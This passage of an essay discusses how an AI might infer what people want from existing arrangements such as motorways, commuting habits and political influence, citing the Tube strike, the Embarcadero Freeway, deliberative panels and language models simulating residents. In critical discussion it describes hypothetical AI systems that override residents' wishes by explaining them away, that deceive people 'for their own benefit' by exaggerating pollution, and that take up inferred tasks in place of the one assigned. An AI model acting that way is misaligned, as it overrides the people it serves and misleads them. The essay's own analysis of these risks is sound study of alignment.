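Policy 2 has 30 points more support than policy 1 among both rich and poor, and its chance of becoming law is 10 points higher. The same is true of policy 4 compared with policy 3, so within each pair, the chance of becoming law rises equally with support from either group. But if an analyst fits a line to all four policies, the line for the poor is flat, while the line for the rich rises by nearly 5 points for every 10 points of support. The poor seem to have no influence because the pair of policies they like more has a lower chance of becoming law to begin with.

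Enns finds this pattern in Gilens's data and concludes that the data don't show policymakers ignoring people on low or middle incomes. The data don't show equal influence either, and Enns thinks they can't show how influence differs between income groups. In Enns's analysis of the public as a whole, policy follows public opinion, even after controlling for the positions of business and other interest groups.

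Andrew Gelman (2026) asks how much this changes in a published exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"…*. Policies the rich like more than the poor do are still more likely to become law, which is close to what most people mean when they say the rich have more influence. Enns replies that policymakers don't have the information to track differences in support between income groups, so something else probably explains the gap.

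The invented table is consistent with a government that listens more to the rich, but also with one that listens equally to everyone and tends to pass certain kinds of law that the rich happen to prefer. The evidence that poorer Americans have no influence is weak, so an AI should reject that claim, but it has no good reason to assume that everyone has equal influence.

The data also contain very little information about the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such a family can't fund a political campaign, and its views are a poor guide to a billionaire's.

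### When people agree

Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) reports on *When do the Rich Win?*, a study by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien. The study found that the rich and the middle class agree on more than 90% of policies, and that when they disagree, the rich win only a little more often.

When groups agree on a policy, unequal influence harms neither of them. The couple who both want to spend 70 on $x$ will spend 70 whatever their weights are, so their spending can't reveal those weights. An AI can therefore learn a lot about what people want from decisions on which everyone agreed, but nothing about whose wishes would have counted if they had disagreed. It should be most careful when applying what it has learned to a new question on which they disagree.

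Agreement on the policies in a survey may also be misleading, because surveys mostly cover proposals already under discussion. A reader commenting on Gelman's article suggests that no policy reaches that stage unless at least some of the richest 1% support it. If this hypothesis is right, counting who wins would miss much of their influence, just as Dahl's method would have missed US Steel's influence in Gary.

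## What further evidence can correct the inference?

Observing more of the same arrangements won't correct for habit, switching costs, unequal influence or status quo bias, because these affect every new observation too. An AI needs evidence from situations where the cause it suspects is absent or has recently changed. The right situation depends on the cause. For example, a strike can show whether commuters knew about better routes, but not whether the city built its railways in the right places.

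### Habit and ignorance

People often repeat a choice without comparing it with the alternatives. Someone may take the same train for ten years because it was the first route they tried. An AI that counted each journey as a fresh decision would overestimate how much they like the route.

One way to check the inference is to see what people do after something forces them to try another option. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. It defines each commuter's usual journey by the stations where they most often started and finished before the strike. All the stations were open again on 7 February, so anyone who kept a new route after that could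 have gone back to the old one.

Some commuters change their route in any given week, so the researchers compared people the strike had disrupted with people it hadn't. The records don't show where passengers change trains, which makes it hard to tell who was in which group. The researchers therefore tried three definitions. These are their results for 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every working morning before the strike:

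| Who counts as disrupted | Extra share on a different route afterwards |
|---|---|
| People who left their usual route during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
| People whose usual first or last station closed | 2.6 points |
| People whose journey became much longer or shorter | 1.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the cut-off |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first figure because the other definitions put many disrupted people in the comparison group. The second, for example, counts someone whose connecting station closed as undisrupted. But the first definition has its own problem, since people who left their usual route may have had better alternatives or been readier to change. Commuters had no control over which stations closed, so the second figure is safer evidence that the disruption itself changed what people did.

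By any of these definitions, most people went back. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers say 95% of commuters gained nothing from the disruption.

Some people had missed a better route partly because the Tube map shows the order of stations but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train. The researchers measured the distortion around each station by comparing real distances with distances on the map. In several of their tests, disrupted commuters were less likely to return to their old route if the map was more misleading near their usual stations, so their old routes had partly reflected mistaken beliefs about London's geography.

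Disrupted commuters' journeys became about 20 seconds shorter on average, relative to other commuters' journeys. If one in twenty of them accounted for the whole gain, each saved between six and seven minutes per trip. Larcom and colleagues calculate that staying with the old route would have been rational only if trying the best alternative for one day cost a commuter more than £380, and they conclude that people experiment too little.

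An AI should therefore treat a long habit as good evidence that an option is acceptable, but as weak evidence that it is better than untried options. It could suggest trying an alternative once. Someone who then goes back to the old option gives better evidence of their preference. The strike was a harsh trial of other routes, though, because trains were crowded and less frequent. The data also end about a week after the strike, so some people may have returned to their old routes later.

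A forced trial can also involve a whole city, as Stockholm's congestion charge did, but it is then harder to tell whether people have learned something or just got used to the change.

### When change becomes cheap

If switching costs keep an arrangement in place, an AI can look for a moment when those costs fall or when keeping the arrangement becomes expensive. Suppose that replacing a motorway with a boulevard would cost 100. If the city keeps the motorway, this shows only that it values the replacement at 100 or less. An earthquake then damages the motorway, and repairs would cost 70. Replacing it now costs only 30 more than keeping it, so a city that replaces it must value the replacement at more than 30. If the same people made both decisions and wanted the same things each time, they value the replacement at between 30 and 100.

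San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway, a double-decked road along the waterfront, seems to be a good example. Many residents had disliked it since before it opened. According to King (2024), in *Who Regrets Tearing Down the Embarcadero Freeway?*, the city's Board of Supervisors voted in 1985 to replace it, with only two members against. One of the two, Richard Hongisto, then collected signatures to put the question to voters.

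In June 1986 the city rejected two advisory measures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 San Francisco Measures Lose* (1986), 68% voted against simply removing the freeway, and 58% voted against replacing it with boulevards, promenades and better public transport. The second measure got nearly 11,000 more votes in favour. Some of those voters may have wanted boulevards but not an empty space, while others may have responded to the more attractive wording.

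The vote gave every voter equal weight, but the other distortions remained. Some people relied on the freeway to reach Chinatown and North Beach, and others feared that removing it would open the waterfront to developers. Mayor Dianne Feinstein, who had campaigned for removal, thought voters had reasoned that "it's up there, so let's not take it down".

The Loma Prieta earthquake badly damaged the Embarcadero Freeway in 1989. The estimated cost of strengthening it kept rising until the supervisors voted in September 1990 to demolish it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *End of the Road Arrives for Embarcadero Freeway*. The demolition cost $3.2 million. Livable City's *Loma Prieta* reports that the vote was only 6–5 and that the state's engineers had wanted to replace the freeway.

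Voters made the first decision and supervisors made the second, so the two decisions don't show that the earthquake revealed what San Franciscans had wanted all along. The supervisors had already supported removal before the earthquake, by a larger margin than they did afterward. The two decisions therefore don't give both an upper and a lower bound on how much either group valued removal. Many people still objected. Art Agnos, the mayor who championed demolition, told Seattle Weekly that Chinatown's shopkeepers closed their shops and marched on city hall, and that he lost the next election because he lost Chinatown's votes.

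The same earthquake damaged the city's Central Freeway, and this time voters decided what to do about it. In 1997 they approved a measure to strengthen and widen it, one of four measures on the project in two years, according to SFCTA's *Implications of Relocating the Central Freeway Touchdown Ramps* (2019). NBC Bay Area reports that they later voted to tear it down. An AI that learned only from the first vote would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that learned from the last. The planning group SPUR (2010), in *Issue 489*, counts the removal of both freeways as a great success, but this is weak evidence of what residents wanted at the time, because people often come to approve of what they have.

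Newly built places can provide similar evidence without a disaster. Suppose a developer builds a town on empty farmland and offers similar homes at the same price on two streets, one with shops and a tram stop and the other with large gardens and garages. Nobody has to demolish anything to get either, so the buyers' choices are better evidence of what they want than the addresses of people in an old suburb. But the developer decides what to offer, and the buyers aren't typical, since people who would hate to live in any new town have stayed away. History can also affect the buyers' choices, because if most jobs are in an older city that people can reach only by car, many buyers will need a garage whatever kind of street they prefer.

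### Giving each person equal weight

A shift in bargaining power, like the one British child benefit caused, can reveal whose wishes an arrangement reflects, but such shifts are rare. It is more direct to ask a random sample of people what they want and count each answer once. This method includes people who would never attend a planning meeting, and it doesn't depend on who won past disputes.

But giving people equal weight can still give their interests unequal weight. In the invented example of drivers and neighbours, a survey that asked only whether people supported removing the motorway would find a two-to-one majority against removal, even though removal would bring a net benefit. An AI also has to ask how much the road matters to people, and they can easily exaggerate when they don't have to give anything up to support their answer.

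In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe other faults in surveys about local projects. The projects are usually hypothetical, the way a question presents a project can change how many people support it, and each new site or group needs a new sample.

Deliberative panels, such as citizens' assemblies, try to get more considered answers. Organisers select people at random, give them information and time to discuss an issue, and then ask for recommendations. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, studied a panel of people from New Haven and nearby towns who discussed expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who hadn't yet.

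The Yale Daily News reported that support for sharing tax revenue rose over the weekend, while support for the airport stayed high. The airport was already a prominent local issue, unlike tax sharing. Discussion may therefore matter most when people start without a firm opinion, though two issues are too few to establish this.

Panels can be unreliable too, because they are often small. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) found that the median panel in an international database had only 40 members. If 60% of the population supports a policy, the share of supporters on a random panel of that size could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%, and about one in eight such panels would have no majority in favour. With 1,000 members, the margin of error would be only about 3 points either way.

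A panel's members also influence each other, so its conclusion is more like one Music Lab world than 40 separate opinions. A second panel with the same instructions might reach a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto suggest combining several independent panels, but this is expensive and technically difficult.

Few people take part when organisers approach them. In the New Haven study, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. Those who do may also be unusual. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* finds that members of Lisbon's assembly, which didn't balance its membership by social group, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more education.

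Spada and Peixoto think panels would often be more useful if they focused on people whom existing institutions leave out. For example, an AI that suspected a town's housing rules ignored renters could learn more from a panel of renters, including some who wanted to move there, than from 40 people meant to represent everybody.

### Can language models stand in for residents?

Asking a language model to play thousands of residents would be much cheaper than a survey. Cai and colleagues tested this approach against the answers of 843 people in an American survey about affordable housing, who had rated from 1 to 4 their support for a project two miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The researchers asked eight language models the same questions, giving them each imaginary resident's political affiliation and whether that resident owned or rented their home.

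Among real people, support fell by 0.47 points on average when the project was closer. It fell by 0.29 points more among owners than among renters. The best model, Qwen 2.5 14B, came close to this second figure, but only because its errors for different political groups partly cancelled out:

| Political group | Extra fall among owners, real people | Extra fall among owners, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.19 | 0.18 |
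| Republicans | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Independents | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Qwen's simulated residents also agreed with each other far too much, with the variance of their answers in a typical group about a tenth of the real figure. Question order had no clear effect on real people, but asking about the nearby project first changed Qwen's gap between owners and renters by 0.37 points, more than the gap itself. Other models did worse. With Llama 3.1 8B, support fell more among renters than among owners, and with Mistral 7B, support rose when the project was closer.

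These small models were far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which might do much better. But even a good match with past surveys wouldn't make a model's answers new evidence about a particular town, because the model has to extrapolate from what people elsewhere have written or said. Some groups have also left far more of a record than others. An AI could use simulated residents to find confusing survey questions before asking real people, but it would be a mistake to count their answers as votes.

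### Reversal tests for status quo bias

Surveys and panels can give everyone an equal say and still favour the present, because most people may share a bias towards it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose detecting this bias by asking people who think that increasing something would make things worse whether decreasing it would too. If they say yes, they should be able to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

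Suppose a town limits buildings to four storeys, and its residents oppose raising the limit to five. An AI could ask whether they would like to lower it to three. If they oppose that too, they might have good reasons to keep the limit at four. For example, the fire brigade's ladders might reach only the fourth floor, and the town might badly need homes. If their only reason is that four storeys feels normal, the AI should give less weight to their opposition. It couldn't learn from this test whether three or five would be better.

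The argument assumes that the present level is unlikely to just happen to be the best one nearby. Bostrom and Ord accept that there is sometimes a reason why the present level is best. The size of the human heart, for example, is probably about right because evolution selected it. Similarly, four-storey streets can suit a town's residents if they moved there because they liked them. High transition costs or a serious risk of harm can also be good reasons to oppose change in both directions.

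Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to deal with such reasons. In their example, a poison lowers everyone's intelligence and a permanent treatment restores it. When the poison later disappears, people become more intelligent than they were at the start. If nobody would want to prevent this gain, the treatment would probably have been a good idea even without the poison.

The same test could apply to a city whose residents oppose a congestion charge because they think the centre has about the right amount of traffic. Suppose a bridge closure would send 5,000 extra cars a day through the centre, so the residents accept a charge that keeps traffic at its old level. When the bridge reopens, traffic will fall below that level unless the city drops the charge. If the residents would rather keep the charge and have less traffic, there is a strong case that the charge would have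 been worth introducing even if the bridge had never closed.

This works because "keeping the status quo" can mean keeping traffic at its old level or leaving the present policy alone, and the test makes the two conflict. But it can mislead if the first change is expensive. A city that builds a tram line while its railway is flooded may sensibly keep the tram after the railway reopens, because the line is already paid for. That doesn't show that the tram would have been worth building without the flood. People may also have got used to the change by the time of the second question. Bostrom and Ord doubt this would matter much in realistic cases, but the evidence from Stockholm suggests that it could for a congestion charge.

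Nebel (2015) raises a deeper objection in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, arguing that preferring the status quo can be rational. Nebel draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or slightly better. Residents might refuse to swap their old market hall for a slightly larger or slightly smaller one because either change would destroy a building they value. That reason is a good answer to the reversal test, and an AI that dismissed it as bias would be ignoring something they care about.

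This objection protects only some arrangements. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any trouble or expense, and notes that many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the present rule. An AI could ask whether people value the particular thing they have or would be as happy with a replacement that did the same job. Even when they value the particular thing, Nebel treats this as only one reason to keep it, which a large enough improvement could outweigh. Clarke (2016) also argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think.

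### What remains uncorrected

None of this evidence corrects for adaptive preferences, because commuters trying a new route and people answering a survey or a reversal question all judge by the tastes they already have. The evidence is also limited to options that somebody has built or thought to ask about. Commuters learned about other routes through London from the strike, but nothing about a line that London never built. Even perfect evidence of what everyone wants wouldn't settle how much each person's wishes should count. Whether to give everyone equal weight or give extra weight to the people who would lose most is a moral choice.

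The next table matches each distortion with evidence that can reduce it.

| Distortion | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Habit and ignorance | What people keep doing after something forces them to try an alternative | The trial may be unpleasant or too short |
| Switching costs | Decisions after damage, or in newly built places | Different people may be deciding, and they still have limited options |
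| Unequal influence | Random surveys and deliberative panels | Simple votes ignore how much people care, and panels are often small and unrepresentative |
| Status quo bias | Reversal and double reversal tests | People may have good reasons to keep what they have |

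## How far should an AI defer to existing arrangements?

An AI often has to act before anyone has surveyed the residents or an earthquake has damaged the motorway. How far it should trust the status quo depends on what it plans to do. Lindner and Shah point out that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. The mess is still a good reason for a robot not to throw away the papers on his floor, since he may need them. But it is a poor reason to put new papers on the floor, and an even worse one to scatter papers around the kitchen.

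The robot could use what it infers from Bob's room to avoid damaging what exists, to continue or copy it, or to change other places to match it. Evidence strong enough to justify avoiding damage can be much too weak to justify the other uses.

### Why avoiding damage needs less evidence

Suppose an action brings a gain of $G$ if people want the motorway and a loss of $L$ if they don't. If the AI thinks they want it with probability $p$, the action is worthwhile on average when

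$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

The next table applies this to three invented decisions.

| Use | Decision | Gain if people want the road | Loss if they don't | How sure the AI must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid damage | Lay a new water main around the road, not through it | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Continue | Rebuild the road when it wears out | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Reshape | Build similar roads through other districts | 50 | 450 | 90% |

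In the earlier example of a road that had stood for sixty years, an AI that ignored switching costs was 94% sure that people wanted the road, so it would lay the pipe around it, rebuild it, and copy it elsewhere. An AI that was unsure about switching costs was 68% sure, so it would do the first two but not copy the road elsewhere. An AI that knew removal was very expensive was 53% sure, so it would only lay the pipe around the road.

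Switching costs can also justify keeping an arrangement where it already exists without justifying its use elsewhere. An AI that maintains Spanish railways should match the Spanish gauge, but one that designs the first railway on a remote island has no such reason to copy Spain.

A more general argument for caution comes from Shah and Krasheninnikov, who note that people want chores done, but that most other changes to a home would make it worse. A robot that doesn't know what Alice wants is therefore right to leave most things alone. This is a good argument against careless changes, but not against a plan that people have thought through. Shah and colleagues also doubt that a robot should take up tasks it has inferred from a room, because it might do those instead of the task Alice gave it.

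Leaving things alone can also do harm. Suppose the city asks the AI whether to reject a plan to remove the motorway. Keeping the road would do 150 units of harm if people don't want it, and bring the same gain of 100 units if they do. The AI would then need to be 60% sure that people want the road before advising the city to keep it.

### Knowledge that nobody can explain

One reason to defer is that an old practice may be useful in ways nobody remembers. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke argued that each person's reason is limited, so people do better to draw on what earlier generations learned. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek described how such learning could happen. Groups follow different customs, the groups with more useful customs do better, and others copy them. A custom can spread this way even if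 nobody understands why it works.

A village may have a custom of never building on a certain meadow. If the meadow floods about once a century, an AI with fifty years of weather records might find no flood in them and treat the meadow as cheap, empty land.

In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton argued for deferring to existing arrangements at least until their purpose is understood. He imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would refuse permission until the reformer had found out what the fence was for, and might then allow its removal.

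Hayek's argument offers little support for a motorway that a state agency designed all at once, because the road never had to compete with alternatives. Hayek distrusted central planners because they lack the local knowledge spread among millions of people, which is a better argument against building the road than for keeping it. But since the road was built, residents have adjusted to it with shops, delivery routes and shortcuts that no planner knows about. An AI that proposes removing the road should expect to miss some of these.

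### Plans that depend on the present order

People also make plans assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted the fulfilment of such natural expectations as part of what people ordinarily mean by justice. Someone who bought a house twenty miles from work because a motorway made the commute bearable would lose a lot if the city removed the motorway, even if no resident had wanted it built.

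This is a good reason to avoid sudden changes, but rarely a reason to keep an arrangement forever. The city could announce the removal ten years ahead, improve the trains first, or compensate the people who lose most.

### Cohen's case for keeping what has value

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gives three reasons for the bias towards existing valuable things that Nebel draws on. People can value something as the particular thing it is, they can value it because of their relation to it, and they should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

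The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, expresses it roughly as a rule that $y$ should replace an existing thing $x$ only if

$$v(y)-v(x)>\Delta(x)$$

Here $v$ is each thing's value in itself, and $\Delta(x)$ is the extra weight that $x$ gets because it already exists. If an old market hall is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 20, a city should replace it with a building worth 125 but not with one worth 110.

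An AI would need a figure for $\Delta$, and Cohen doesn't provide one. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how much this consideration should count when it conflicts with others. The AI may not always need a separate bias, though. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's examples. If the hall's age adds to its value, the AI can include this in $v(x)$.

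Bader also finds that a rule giving extra weight to whatever exists can protect a decision it originally ruled out, which matters for path dependence. Suppose a neighbourhood is worth 100, a motorway in its place would be worth 110, a tunnel would be worth 125, and whichever exists gets an extra 20. The neighbourhood then counts for 120, so the city should build the tunnel but not the motorway. If the city builds the motorway anyway, the motorway counts for 130, so the city should keep it rather than replace it with the tunnel.

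### When the people who pay had no say

These arguments are weaker when officials imposed an arrangement on the people who bear its costs, but they don't all weaken equally.

The argument that customs carry hidden knowledge is weakened the most. Customs improve through trial and error only if people can drop the ones that hurt them. If they can't, a custom may last because it suits whoever has the power to keep it, as the smoke in Gary may have suited US Steel. Chesterton's advice to learn why a fence was put up before removing it is still useful, but the reason can count in favour of removal. Suppose an AI finds that officials chose a motorway's route to clear out a Black neighbourhood. That purpose is no reason to keep the road, but the AI should still check whether the road has gained other uses since, such as a fast route to a hospital.

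The argument from people's plans holds up best, because even people who never wanted the road have organised their lives around it. Some tenants may be able to afford their flats only because the road is noisy, and could lose them if removing it raises rents. But the interchange forced more than 10,000 people out of Overtown, and they had plans too. An AI that considers only present plans ignores theirs, because the road ended them. Present plans are therefore more useful for deciding how a city should make a change than whether it should make one.

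Cohen's argument depends on whether the existing thing is valuable. It would have been a good reason to protect the commercial centre of Tremé before Interstate 10 destroyed it, but it is a much weaker reason to protect the motorway there now.

Bader asks whether there should also be a bias *against* bad things that already exist, a question Cohen doesn't address. Such a bias could lead a city to keep making things worse while each change looks like an improvement. Suppose a bad arrangement has a value of −10 but counts as 5 worse because it exists. At −15, it looks worse than a replacement with a value of −12, so the city switches. The replacement now exists, so it counts as −17, and an alternative with a value of −15 looks better. An AI that tries to undo old injustices should therefore judge a replacement as strictly as the arrangement it would replace.

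### Explaining away what people want

An AI that has learned to look for the effects of power could override things that people do want. Suppose a city's past decisions suggest that removing the motorway would bring its neighbours a gain of 1,500 and its drivers a loss of 2,000. If the city counts everyone equally, those are the real figures and the road should stay. But if the AI wrongly believes that the city counts the neighbours' interests at only 0.3 of their real value, it will conclude that they would gain 5,000 and recommend removing the road. That would leave residents 500 worse off overall, even before they pay for the demolition.

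An AI that dismissed drivers' support for a motorway as habit would make a mistake similar to one experts have made before. In 1939, federal officials described the areas around American downtowns as slums and proposed to clear them, giving little weight to the possibility that residents wanted to stay.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't separate people's errors from their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that researchers who give an AI a list of human biases may leave out important ones, and the AI will infer the wrong preferences. Edelman and colleagues warn that if an assistant tries to infer people's "true" values without principled limits, it may read arbitrary interpretations into their behaviour.

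Power is an especially tempting explanation because even silence can look like evidence of it, as in the dispute over Gary's dirty air. The AI should therefore require specific evidence before accepting it, such as a record of who could block the route or what similar people did in a city where no single group dominated.

An AI should also apply the same standard to arrangements it favours. If it discounts support for a motorway because people have got used to the road, it should discount the support Stockholm's congestion charge gained after its introduction for the same reason.

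When the AI still can't tell, it can suggest a change that is easy to undo. Closing the motorway on Sundays for a few months would inconvenience drivers, but it would do much less harm than demolishing a road they turn out to need.

### Treating the status quo as a starting point

Shah would use the reward inferred from a room as a prior to update, not as something to maximise. The robot tries to maximise a reward function that only the human knows, and it studies the room to help work out what the human wants. Shah and colleagues also suggest that when an instruction conflicts with the inferred preferences, the robot could tell the human about the conflict and ask what she wants.

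Suppose a council asks such an AI for quieter streets. The AI would leave the motorway alone at first, but it would tell the council that most of the noise comes from there and ask whether it may consider changing the road. This seems right for decisions where the AI mainly has to avoid damage, and it lets people correct the AI before it does anything drastic.

The prior still has to be reasonable. Suppose a careful survey produces answers that are four times as likely if residents don't want the road as if they do. An AI that started out 94% sure they wanted it would still be 80% sure, while one that started out 53% sure would fall to 22%. An AI that ignores switching costs could therefore give the wrong advice even after asking all the right questions.

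The main weakness of this approach is that a city has no single person, like Alice, whom the AI can ask. If the AI takes its corrections from the council, it will learn what the council wants, and the people beside the road may have no more influence than before. Asking the residents is better, but their preferences may have adapted to the road. The AI would then count the road's history twice, once when it observed the road and again when it heard the residents' answers.

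### Setting a floor under what people want

Kazeev and Phan reject aligning AI with people's combined preferences, because those preferences often help keep bad institutions going. In one survey they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. An AI that adapted to this custom would help more people use connections, and so make it harder to get a job without them.

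Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that every AI system should meet, whatever the local preferences are. The AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem and not just pleasing the user, and it must be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. Beyond this minimum, they think the AI should adapt to people's different values. On disagreements where neither side is simply correct, such as growth versus conservation, they want it to present the range of reasonable views.

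This AI would give residents accurate figures for the motorway's noise, journey times and removal cost, and explain the main arguments on each side, but it would probably not say whether to keep the road. If officials asked it to invent a traffic forecast or help them evade a legally required hearing, it would refuse.

The honesty requirement also partly protects against an AI that thinks it knows best. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI that cares only about good outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own benefit, so they treat honesty as a limit that no good outcome can justify crossing. Even if the AI were sure residents would be happier without the motorway, it couldn't exaggerate the pollution to persuade them.

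They are also cautious about imposing better institutions from outside, citing the attempts to build new states in Iraq and Afghanistan as examples of what happens when institutions lack local legitimacy. Similarly, a city that removed a road because an AI had correctly identified an old injustice could still fail if residents saw the decision as another one imposed on them by outsiders.

The main weakness of the floor is that it doesn't settle whose interests count. Kazeev and Phan defend each part of it with a test that doesn't depend on people's preferences, such as whether a forecast comes true. But no such test can show how many minutes of a driver's time are worth an hour of a neighbour's sleep. They also let the user's goal determine what counts as success, so an AI working for a highway agency might competently, honestly and lawfully find the route with the least political resistance.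 Tennessee won its case over Interstate 40 in North Nashville, so a requirement to obey the law might not have stopped that road.

### Changing the institutions as well

Edelman and colleagues start from the problem that an AI doing exactly what its operator wants can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's interests. They propose "full-stack alignment", which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. In one of their examples, which resembles the history of American highways, a powerful company uses an AI to get permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically.

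They suggest that AI systems could also represent the residents and negotiate limits on such a project as quickly as the company's AI can plan it. These representatives would need to know more than whether residents support the road. Edelman and colleagues describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one of the resulting values instead of another in a particular situation. The method combines these judgements into a graph that shows which values people consider wisest in each situation.

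In the interview, a driver who wants to keep the motorway might explain that it lets them reach a sick parent quickly, while a neighbour who wants it removed might talk about their children's sleep. Both might accept a lower speed limit at night, but a survey with only the options of keeping or removing the road would not reveal that.

The early evidence is encouraging but limited. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own value didn't win. But the example Edelman and colleagues describe is about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. People may accept losing an argument about a chatbot's advice more easily than losing one about a road outside their bedroom window. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their general approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

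An AI representative could also attribute values to residents that they don't hold. The risk is greatest when it has to respond to a new proposal before it can ask them. There is seldom a good reason to decide that quickly about a motorway that will stand for decades, so the city could require the AI to consult the residents first.

The hardest part may be getting started. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly proposes that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards an AI follows. Kazeev and Phan object that if some of the parties hold harmful values, the negotiation may endorse those values. Unequal power causes a related problem even when everyone means well, because somebody has to decide who takes part and whether the result is binding. A council that has ignored the motorway's neighbours for fifty years could easily give them a hearing and then ignore them again. To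 prevent this, the neighbours would need some power of their own, such as a right to block construction until the city has answered their objections.
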